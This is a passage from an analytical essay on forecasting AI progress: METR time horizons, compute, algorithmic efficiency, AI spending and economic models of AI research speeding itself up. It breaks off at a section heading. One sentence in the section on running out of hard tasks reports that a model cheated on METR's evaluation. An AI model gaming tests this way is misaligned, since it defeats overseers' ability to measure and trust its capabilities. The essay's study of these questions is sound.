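Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is eight hours, the system completes half of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 99% of five-minute tasks. This logistic curve describes a single system on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't imply that progress from one system to the next will level off.

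At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knows which tasks the model reliably completes can hand those over even though the average success rate looks poor.

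### The doubling times

From 2019 to late 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161), and since 2024 every 89 days. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the data up to March 2025, but an exponential matched the data much better than either.

Part of the recent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the AI systems were the same.

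The first five rows below are METR's January figures. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
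|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

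The intervals are too wide to rank neighbouring systems with confidence, but the rise from minutes to many hours is far larger than any interval.

### Running out of hard tasks

Claude Mythos Preview was the last system METR added to this plot, in May 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. According to Metavert, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the system cheated.

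A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly everything in it, so their scores no longer show which is better. This now happens quickly even with very hard tests. When Epoch AI opened Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month. Scores on the test have to level off near 100% even if AI keeps getting better at mathematics.

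On 20 November 2026, METR published a replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend on checkable software tasks has therefore continued past the point where the old plot stopped.

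### A straight line on another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time. The index doesn't stop at 100%, because harder tests can be added. It has risen linearly, by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since.

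This is compatible with METR's exponential. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. If β is 1, a system's odds on an eight-hour task double when its horizon grows from one hour to two, and also when it grows from ten hours to twenty. An index that counts each doubling as one point would rise by a steady two or three points a year while the horizon in hours grew exponentially.

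Nguyen and Fithian found almost exactly this in METR's data. They estimated each system's ability from its successes and failures, without converting the result into minutes. These ability scores correlate almost perfectly with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The same test results can therefore show linear growth in AI ability and exponential growth in AI's time horizon.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" lack a proper unit. No measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

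Neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index measures the value of the work AI can do, which limits their use in economic forecasts. Doubling the horizon from one week to two might open up a lot of new work or very little, depending on how much of the economy consists of self-contained tasks of that length. METR's scale is at least in units of time, which a manager can interpret, while a point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index.

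Both scales show faster progress since about 2024, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But it may be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which the AI has no access to outside tools, but the data cover only about a year before the change, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

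Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index have since sped up again. METR estimates that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain.

### Testing the logistic forecast

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and estimated that the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. They used 15 leading systems. The newest, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, was released on 19 November 2025 and had a time horizon of just under three hours.

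A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated at the time that o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 1.6 hours and that GPT-5, released in August, had one of 2.3 hours. If the inflection point fell between those dates, the ceiling would be roughly three to five hours.

The simple logistic curve has failed as a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that November, already had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than three months later, and even the lower end of its interval is above the implied ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about ten times the ceiling.

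The logistic curve had fitted past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But this comparison favours the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A 20-minute error counts the same whether a system's horizon is four minutes or three hours, so the few newest systems dominate the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally at any length. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues don't present the curve as a rigorous forecast.

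The second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. One is the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text. The other is reasoning before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The fit puts the inflection point for the base model in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves grows exponentially until the first curve starts to level off, then slows as each of the others does the same, and flattens after the last one. A long exponential trend may therefore consist of separate advances, each of which eventually stops adding growth. In this account, growth continues only if new methods keep arriving.

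METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown, but this isn't a strong test because little time has passed since June 2026. METR rejects logistic fits for now, mainly because it has seen no sign of slowing.

### Whether every doubling is the same advance

METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used data from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with length. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises by about the same amount per doubling, as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

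Their version is better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it hasn't yet used, by all twelve scores they compared. It mainly changes the estimates for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates move outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. Their finding does imply that some of the growth around the time of GPT-4 took only small gains in ability, because systems were crossing the range where task length hardly affects difficulty. The later doublings, from half an hour to many hours, took larger gains.

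It also makes extrapolation riskier, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks much longer than 30 hours. If difficulty flattens again in that range, horizons could jump from weeks to months with little real improvement in AI. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving at its old pace.

An individual model's time horizon estimate can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing sweeping conclusions from 14 tasks. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks in the first version, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The estimate was this low because the model failed every two- to four-hour task, which lowered the whole curve.

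Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about these times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

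The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. They finish faster, so long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this. Even so, the slope is much better established than the horizon of any particular system.

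### From test tasks to real work

METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do an experienced employee's day of work, much of which draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

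The tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Software tests can check whether code returns the right answer, but a project's maintainers also need code that others can read and that fits the rest of the program. A person may still have to rewrite code that passes every test before the maintainers accept it.

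METR's November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they rated the newest systems' designs as borderline above the bar, compared with clearly below it a year earlier. AI is improving at this kind of work as well, though nobody has a reliable trend line for it, and METR's Matt Putz expects one to remain difficult to establish.

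OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of checks on the training of new models, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

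Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the time-horizon trend badly overstates what AI can do. The 80% horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with 80% reliability. For the same AI systems, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's figures imply that the horizon is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

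These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Without METR measurements for the systems, Naam converted their scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, such as those that require a file the agent can't access. If one task in five is impossible at every length, no system will ever have an 80% horizon. Naam considers this objection and still thinks the charts are wrong.

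The 50% horizon is less sensitive to the problem, but it still shows a gap of ten to twenty times. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on real tasks of two to four hours, while GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours.

A constant gap between AI's performance on tests and at real work would only delay AI's effects. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, which is a delay of about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A widening gap would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. That result is important if it lasts, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend.

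Many jobs need reliability far above 80%. METR thinks the 99% horizon is probably growing at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar, but nobody has measured it. METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

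METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI system could therefore complete programming work that takes a person a week but fail at a task in another job that takes a person a few minutes.

In some fields, a time horizon may not be a meaningful measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which the time people needed to answer questions about videos was a poor predictor of whether AI could answer them. A 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same weak relationship across a broad range of labour-market tasks. When a task's length hardly affects its difficulty for AI, a modest improvement can raise success on short and long tasks alike, and the calculated horizon can jump from minutes to days.

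### Two projections to 2030

The table shows how the 50% horizon on tasks like METR's would grow from an assumed 40 hours at the end of 2026 if it doubled every four months, close to the recent pace, or every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025. It counts 40 hours as a working week and 2,000 hours as a working year.

| End of | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
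|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 week | 1 week |
| 2027 | 8 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 2028 | 1.3 years | 11 weeks |
| 2029 | 10 years | 8.5 months |
| 2030 | 82 years | 2.3 years |

The two projections differ by a factor of 35 after four years, but they are much closer in the near term. In both, AI can complete month-long software tasks by early 2028, well within the five-year window that METR forecast in March 2025.

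If real work continues to lag by a factor of ten, the figures for the end of 2030 become about eight years on the faster path and twelve weeks on the slower one. On the slower path, AI could do only a fraction of the longer projects that firms now give to teams of programmers. On the faster path, the main limit would be whether AI could do the kinds of work that METR's original tasks leave out, rather than the length of a project.

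METR itself considers it fraught to speculate about horizons of months or years, because reasonable choices of tasks could produce quite different trends. Its original tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. None of those tasks tests what someone has to do when spending two years on a new product, such as agreeing on its design with colleagues, finding out what customers want and changing the plan when a supplier fails.

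## Whether compute, algorithms and money can keep growing

How long AI's time horizons keep doubling depends largely on whether developers can keep using more computation, finding algorithms that use it more efficiently, and spending far more money on both. So far, they have done all three every year.

AI companies use computation, or compute, to do research, train new models and run finished ones for users (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). The research often consists of many small trial runs that test new ideas.

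The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace it would grow roughly 3,000-fold by 2030. As chips improve, the price of compute usually falls by around 30% a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so fivefold growth in compute takes 3.5 times as much money each year. A company that spent $200 million on a training run in 2025 would have to spend about $105 billion on one in 2030. That is more than the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing ever, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

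Using the best models has also become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might measure it. The company trains its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. Its methods have therefore become roughly three times as efficient.

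The two best-known estimates for language models are threefold and sixfold a year, but they measure different things. The threefold figure, from *The Price of Progress*, is for running a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because anyone can run them. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, a gain of about threefold a year remained.

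The sixfold figure concerns training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many AI systems on one capability scale and estimates that capability rises by 0.168 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and by 0.297 points a year when compute stays the same. A year of better algorithms therefore raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

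Both figures are imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its threefold estimate a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, which includes six. Ho and colleagues' result depends on which family of models they use to measure the effect of compute. The three families they tried give results from no gain to 50-fold a year. A second method, applied to frontier models, gives about ninefold.

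How fast prices fall also depends on the difficulty of the task. On the science test in *The Price of Progress*, the price of a top score fell 31-fold a year, while the price of a low score fell only 1.7-fold.

Some algorithms also save more compute the more of it a company uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, it would have needed 1/77 at the scale of 2017's training runs. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could trace up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come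 from these two changes saving more as companies used more compute, rather than from a steady flow of new inventions.

Davidson accepts this but thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. In his example, testing the new methods with only the older model's compute lowers the gain from about 3 to 2.5.

Better data also makes a large contribution. In small-scale tests covering 2019 to 2025, Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes a 12-fold efficiency gain to better training text and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. If the two multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimates from larger models.

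### Kaplan's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. The *International AI Safety Report* had estimated in February 2026 that the industry's largest training runs had probably passed that level. A reply by Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

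For earlier years, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found nearly the opposite, attributing 60 to 95% of the gains to compute and data. One reason is that it measured how well models predict text, which they learn in pretraining, the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, can add a great deal of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

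The errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text have shrunk about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The models' scores on capability tests haven't started rising correspondingly faster.

Whether algorithms contribute more than compute also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms provide 41% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale when they improve threefold a year, and 53% when they improve sixfold. Kaplan's statement therefore fits the higher estimates better, unless the compute used in Anthropic's training runs has grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. That is possible, because most of those runs used so little compute.

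Forecasts that infer capability from the size of training runs alone now look unreliable. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. A forecaster watching only compute would think a developer using that little had fallen far behind. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

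But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments and produce training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, ten times the compute makes the same researchers 2.8 times as fast. AI systems now do some of the research as well. So a company's total compute, which depends on chips and electricity, is a better guide to its future progress than its largest training run.

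### Electricity, packaging and memory

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that this could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Doubling would bring the total to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, which means growth of roughly 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

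Fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs doesn't fit within that projection for long. Suppose a run drew 100 megawatts in 2025 and chips do 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. After five years of that growth, a run of the same length would use roughly 3,000 times the compute and draw about 58 gigawatts, half the average power the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Companies could spread a run over more months or improve chips faster, but they would still struggle to keep up the pace until 2030.

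In its outlook, the IEA names delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory as the main obstacles. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers won't build all of them. Packaging joins a processor and stacks of fast memory into one unit, so a packaging shortage delays finished AI chips even when factories can make enough processors.

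Memory is already scarce. AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, quoted in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. AI could therefore at most double its use of today's capacity, which would leave none for phones and computers. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall in both 2026 and 2027. Todd found that the price of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of decline.

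Shortages of memory and chip packaging already hold back growth in compute, but manufacturers can build more factories within a few years. Grid connections are more likely to be the tightest limit towards the end of the decade, because new power lines need permits and usually take longer to build. Even so, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030, so these limits would slow growth in compute rather than stop it.

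### Debt and revenue

The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In late November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing adds to risks in the global financial system, and it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If one such company fails, its suppliers and lenders can lose money at the same time.

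Lenders and shareholders are counting on revenue to keep growing. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

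Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It would need 13 years to bring in that much if revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, but less than two years if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter.

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. On those figures, it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, but OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

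Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Todd asked whether Anthropic's growth would slow once it caught up with OpenAI. The third-quarter figures suggest that it has begun to slow, although a shortage of chips to serve customers could also explain one quarter's result.

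### How many doublings are left

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. If it is now a share a of GDP and can't exceed a share b, it can double log₂(b/a) more times, plus a little for growth in GDP. Suppose the US spends $600 billion a year on AI, or 2% of a $30 trillion GDP, and GDP grows 2% a year.

| Highest share of GDP | Doublings from 2% | Years, if spending doubles every year | Years, if it doubles every two years |
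|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 |

In a country that saves 20% of its output, 10% of GDP is half of what it can invest without borrowing abroad. If spending starts at 1% instead of 2%, there is room for one more doubling. Even if GDP grew 10% a year, spending that doubled annually would reach the 10% ceiling less than four months later than with slower growth.

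### If budgets stop outgrowing the economy

Sceptics attribute the recent trend to a one-time rise in spending. They argue that compute could grow several times faster than chips improved because AI budgets went from a tiny share of the economy to a noticeable one, a rise that can't be repeated. *The Price of Progress* offers some support for this view. About half of the measured progress on its science test accompanied higher spending on running the models, though the share was much smaller in mathematics and programming.

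Advocates reply that falling costs can sustain progress even if budgets grow more slowly. If AI spending only kept pace with GDP, cheaper chips would still increase compute by about 46% a year. With algorithms improving three- to sixfold a year, effective compute would grow four- to ninefold annually, compared with 15- to 30-fold now, when compute grows fivefold. Effective compute would then double a little over half to nearly two thirds as often as it does now. If time horizons slowed by the same proportion, they would double every six or seven months instead of every four.

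That calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at their current rate even if compute grew much more slowly. In Tadepalli's model, algorithms would improve more slowly too, because researchers would have less compute for experiments than on the current trend, and gains that depend on scale would shrink. Researchers can't yet measure the size of this effect because compute has grown quickly throughout the period their estimates cover.

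## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The forecasts of the fastest growth depend on AI doing the research that produces better AI. In *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essays, automated researchers make decades of progress within a few years, and the economic boom follows. If such a feedback loop has started, past trends will understate what AI can do by 2030, even if spending on compute slows. According to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, experts disagree about how likely this is, and some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

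People often call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by the term. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain that some use it for any help AI gives in improving AI, which is already common. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

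### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe research with an ideas production function:

dA/dt = ν × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which for AI can stand for how efficiently software uses computation. dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, R is research effort, and ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how much discovery speeds up when more research happens at once, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

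Dividing by A gives the growth rate, ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1 and research effort stays the same, growth slows as ideas accumulate. But suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), which rises only if λ + φ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, that is the same as

λ/(1 − φ) > 1

This ratio measures how much A eventually rises when research effort increases. If the ratio is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles A. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take for different values of the ratio, if the first takes a year and λ is 0.5.

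| λ/(1 − φ) | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12 months | 44 months | 13 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months |

In the last two rows growth is hyperbolic. With a ratio of 3, A would become infinite in just under five years.

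For the US economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the ratio is only about a third, meaning that productivity has grown about a third as fast as research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25%, implies the same ratio. Automated research could therefore make economic growth accelerate only in combination with machines that build more machines.

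AI software may be different. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put its ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. That range covers nearly every case in the table, from a feedback loop that soon dies out to one that produces runaway progress within a few years.

The range is wide partly because researchers don't know how quickly AI software has been improving. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold therefore raises the ratio by 63%, enough to move it from 0.7 to 1.1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies publish little about how many people and chips they assign to research.

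The condition also assumes that research effort rises one for one with the quality of AI, which isn't true while people still do much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into separate steps and multiplies their elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage change that a step produces for a 1% change in the one before. Suppose AI that is 10% better raises research effort by 8%, and 10% more research effort eventually makes AI 7% better. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.7, and their product is 0.56. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to another 5.6%, then 3.1% and so on, for a total of about 23%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

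A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. Cunningham and Whitfill call the estimates a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They also say an acceleration could end early for several reasons, such as a lack of data or compute for experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

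### Two growth models with a shared author

Anton Korinek co-wrote two papers that reach very different conclusions about automated research. In one, the Anthropic scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. The other, a 2026 paper with Davidson, Basil Halperin and Houlden, presents a model that produces explosive acceleration.

The first result is small because physical tasks hold research back and ideas accumulate slowly. Suppose the economy's stock of ideas grows by 1% a year and AI doubles research effort overnight. With a ratio of a third and no duplicated work, the stock would be only about 3% larger after three and a half years than it would be otherwise. It would eventually be 25% larger, but reaching half of that gain would take about 20 years.

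The two models differ in whether they let research improve AI itself. In the Anthropic scenarios, the modellers set in advance how much work AI can do each year, so no discovery can change it. Korinek and colleagues write that leaving out this feedback is why their model can't produce the explosive growth of the other paper. Their small number is therefore a reasonable estimate of what automated research does for the rest of the economy by 2030, but it isn't evidence against the feedback loop.

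### The compute bottleneck

An AI company can run thousands of copies of an automated researcher, but the experiments they design also need chips. If compute for experiments is scarce, adding more researchers may only increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, again written σ. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, compute stays fixed and research labour becomes L times as large. Research then speeds up by a factor of

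(½ × L^(−(1−σ)/σ) + ½)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L.

| Research labour | Research speed, σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 times | 2 times |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of brilliant AI researchers could only double the pace. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation suggested that labour and compute substitute for each other easily. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, they found that a shortage of either one limits how much the other can contribute.

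Modellers therefore have to assume a value. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model of a pause in AI development, which assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Progress in the model still accelerates sharply, because AI makes research more productive as it improves. Getting from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half three. The 18-month total is an input from the AI Futures Project, so the model illustrates how progress could accelerate but is not evidence of how fast it would happen.

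Advocates reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. They can drop bad ideas sooner, catch bugs before a run starts and test ideas on small models. Every gain in efficiency also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. If training a test model takes a third of the compute it did a year ago, the same data centre can train three times as many.

This reply works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well if companies have to test their ideas at the scale of their newest models, which keep growing. Gundlach and Fogelson found that the Transformer saved far more compute at large scale than in small tests, which suggests that small tests can miss the most valuable ideas. But companies' stocks of chips are still growing quickly, so automated researchers will have more compute than the fixed amount in the table.

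### Measurements at two companies

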